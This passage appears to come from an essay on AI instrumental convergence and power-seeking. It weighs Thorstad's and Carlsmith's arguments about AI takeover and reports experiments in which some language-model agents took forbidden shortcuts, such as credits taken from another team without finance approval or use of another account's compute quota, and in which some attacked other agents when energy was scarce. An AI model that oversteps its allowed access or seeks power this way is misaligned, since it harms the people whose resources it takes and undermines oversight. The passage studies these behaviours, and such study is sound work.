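Deferral can also leave the decision to an agent with different goals. A company might retrain its AI system before the system has spent the money it saved, and the retrained system might spend it in ways the earlier one would have opposed. An agent that expected this would have a reason to commit its resources early. Writers on instrumental convergence often say that agents would try both to gather resources and to preserve their goals, but in this case an agent might have to give up some flexibility to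 protect its goals.

Finally, some agents have little use for more resources. If the extra resources in the example were worth only 0.5, the holding cost of 1 would make waiting a mistake even for an agent that lost nothing by thinking.

### From useful to pursued

Suppose that holding and choosing were both free. It still would not follow that an agent would do whatever it took to get more. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

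- Some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Many would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad points out that money helps people achieve many of their goals, but that they might not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people are glad to receive a salary, far fewer would steal to become rich, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks so few people try to rule the world partly because most find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

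Deferral supports only the claim that resources are useful. It explains why a person could enjoy having an extra million dollars before deciding how to spend it. She probably knows this already, and her reasons for not robbing a bank have nothing to do with lacking a plan for the money.

The best-known argument that AI would go further comes from Joe Carlsmith, whose earlier work Thorstad examines. According to this argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than ones that merely seem attractive to use. Some of the flawed agents will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, which would be a catastrophe.

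Thorstad replies that an AI's goals can be wrong without being dangerous. Nobody would need to fear an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, an AI would have to object far too little to taking power from humanity, or care so much about something else that it would take power anyway. Researchers have seen trained agents pick up unintended goals, including one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad objects that many of these agents were very simple, and that modern language models understand human values much better. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons.

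That answer is weak evidence about what a model would do if it had a task to finish and the means to break a rule. People can explain why theft is wrong and still steal. But Thorstad doesn't need to show that AI systems will be safe, because the paper concludes only that the leading arguments have not established the strongest of the three claims, and deferral doesn't establish it either. Defenders can reply that uncertainty is worrying enough. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would tend to seek power would be ample reason for concern.

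Carlsmith has since accepted part of the criticism. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says earlier work, including Carlsmith's own, was too vague about instrumental convergence. An AI may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to. Carlsmith considers how good the AI's best acceptable option is, how much it wants the power, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how bad failure would be.

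Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping her job is worth 50 to her, having the money 70, and failure −40. If she succeeds, she also loses some value because she dislikes stealing, and a further amount because she has to decide what to do with the money. The last three columns give the average value of attempting the theft.

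| Chance of success | Dislike of stealing | Choosing is free | Choosing costs 10 | Deferral cuts the cost to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 59 | 49 | 57 |
| 99% | 30 | 39 | 29 | 37 |

She should steal only if the attempt is worth more than 50. Deferral changes her decision in the second row, where she is almost certain to succeed and doesn't much mind stealing. In the other two rows she keeps her job even if choosing takes no effort. The effort of choosing can change the decision when the options are otherwise close in value, but risk and scruples will often matter much more.

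Carlsmith also says that an AI must care about events far enough ahead to have time to get power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to obtain more computing power, even if more would help. Deferral makes this condition harder to meet, because a reserve is useful only to an agent that expects to be running, and to care about the result, when an occasion to use it arrives. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are short, but some are not, such as managing retirement savings or helping a company grow for five years. An AI might also accidentally acquire a goal without a time limit, for instance if it learned to prevent harm even in the distant future.

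The argument is simpler if an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a method that avoided anything it disliked doing. Carlsmith says that even a slight advantage from having taken over might then be enough. A small drawback could cancel a slight advantage, so the burden of deciding how to run the world could matter in principle. But an AI that capable could probably make those decisions with little effort, and could leave most things as they were until it had a reason to change them. Being able to defer decisions therefore gives some support to the case that such an AI would seek power, but only once it has little reason to fear failure and a method it doesn't mind using.

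Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, but not at all obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. Only slightly less capable AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to guard against it. Carlsmith also sees many ways to make power-seeking a bad choice for an AI without giving it perfect goals. People can make power-seeking less likely to succeed, give the AI better acceptable options, or train it to dislike breaking rules, much as societies prevent theft partly with locks and partly by teaching children that stealing is wrong.

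### Tests of resource gathering by AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents take resources they shouldn't. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents based on ten language models seven realistic office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and some shortcuts involved resources. In one task, an agent had to stop a cloud service from slowing down after its team ran short of credits. It could reduce the service's computing use and ask for a larger budget, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the shortcut was to run a job on graphics chips through an account that wasn't the agent's own and had a higher quota.

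The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
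| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |

The last row is the most informative about hoarding. When the agents had permission to take the shortcut but didn't need it, they took it in only one run out of 210. An agent that wanted extra credits or computing power for some later purpose might have taken them anyway. But the tasks were short, so the agents had little reason to expect a later use, and not every shortcut involved something they could save.

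Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the 86 cases in which agents broke the rules and found that 83 clearly involved a shortcut towards the assigned task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. This supports the doubt about relying on a model's ability to explain what is wrong. In one run where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

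Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In a smaller follow-up with the two Gemini models, in which the procedure was blocked, the rate fell from 13 runs in 18 to 4 in 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy. Giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect. Having a better acceptable option thus made the agents less likely to break the rules, as we would expect from Carlsmith's account.

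Language model agents have behaved more aggressively when a resource they needed to survive was scarce. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put them in a simulated world with patches of energy, where they could gather, share, reproduce or attack one another, and did not tell them to survive. When energy was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, some of the larger models attacked at rates above 80 per cent. These attacks are not evidence that an agent would build up a reserve, because an agent about to run out of energy needs it immediately. The sharing is slight evidence against hoarding, because a determined hoarder would have kept the surplus.

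*SimulCost* (2026) also gives evidence on whether agents consider how much computation they use when searching for a good choice. Language models chose settings for physics simulations that took a lot of computation to run. Some found an adequate solution early but kept looking for the best one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. Some chose a much finer level of detail than the problem needed, and others stopped too soon and missed solutions that needed less computation. If an agent ignores the resources that searching uses up, they won't deter it from gathering more, and it may waste much of what it has gathered when it finally chooses. The models were spending a resource, though, so the experiment didn't test whether they would save one.

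None of the eight conditions in the office experiment changed how burdensome it was for an agent to deliberate, so the results do not test the argument about deferral directly. A suitable experiment would give agents a series of tasks and charge them for each step of reasoning. Between tasks, agents could keep credits that can buy any tool later, buy particular tools now at a discount, or turn down further credits. The researchers could then raise the charge for reasoning. If the argument about deferral is right, agents should at first buy fewer tools in advance and keep more credits. They should turn down credits only when the charge is so high that earning and later spending them is no longer worthwhile. If the burden of choosing deters agents more than the argument allows, they should start turning down credits at a much lower charge.
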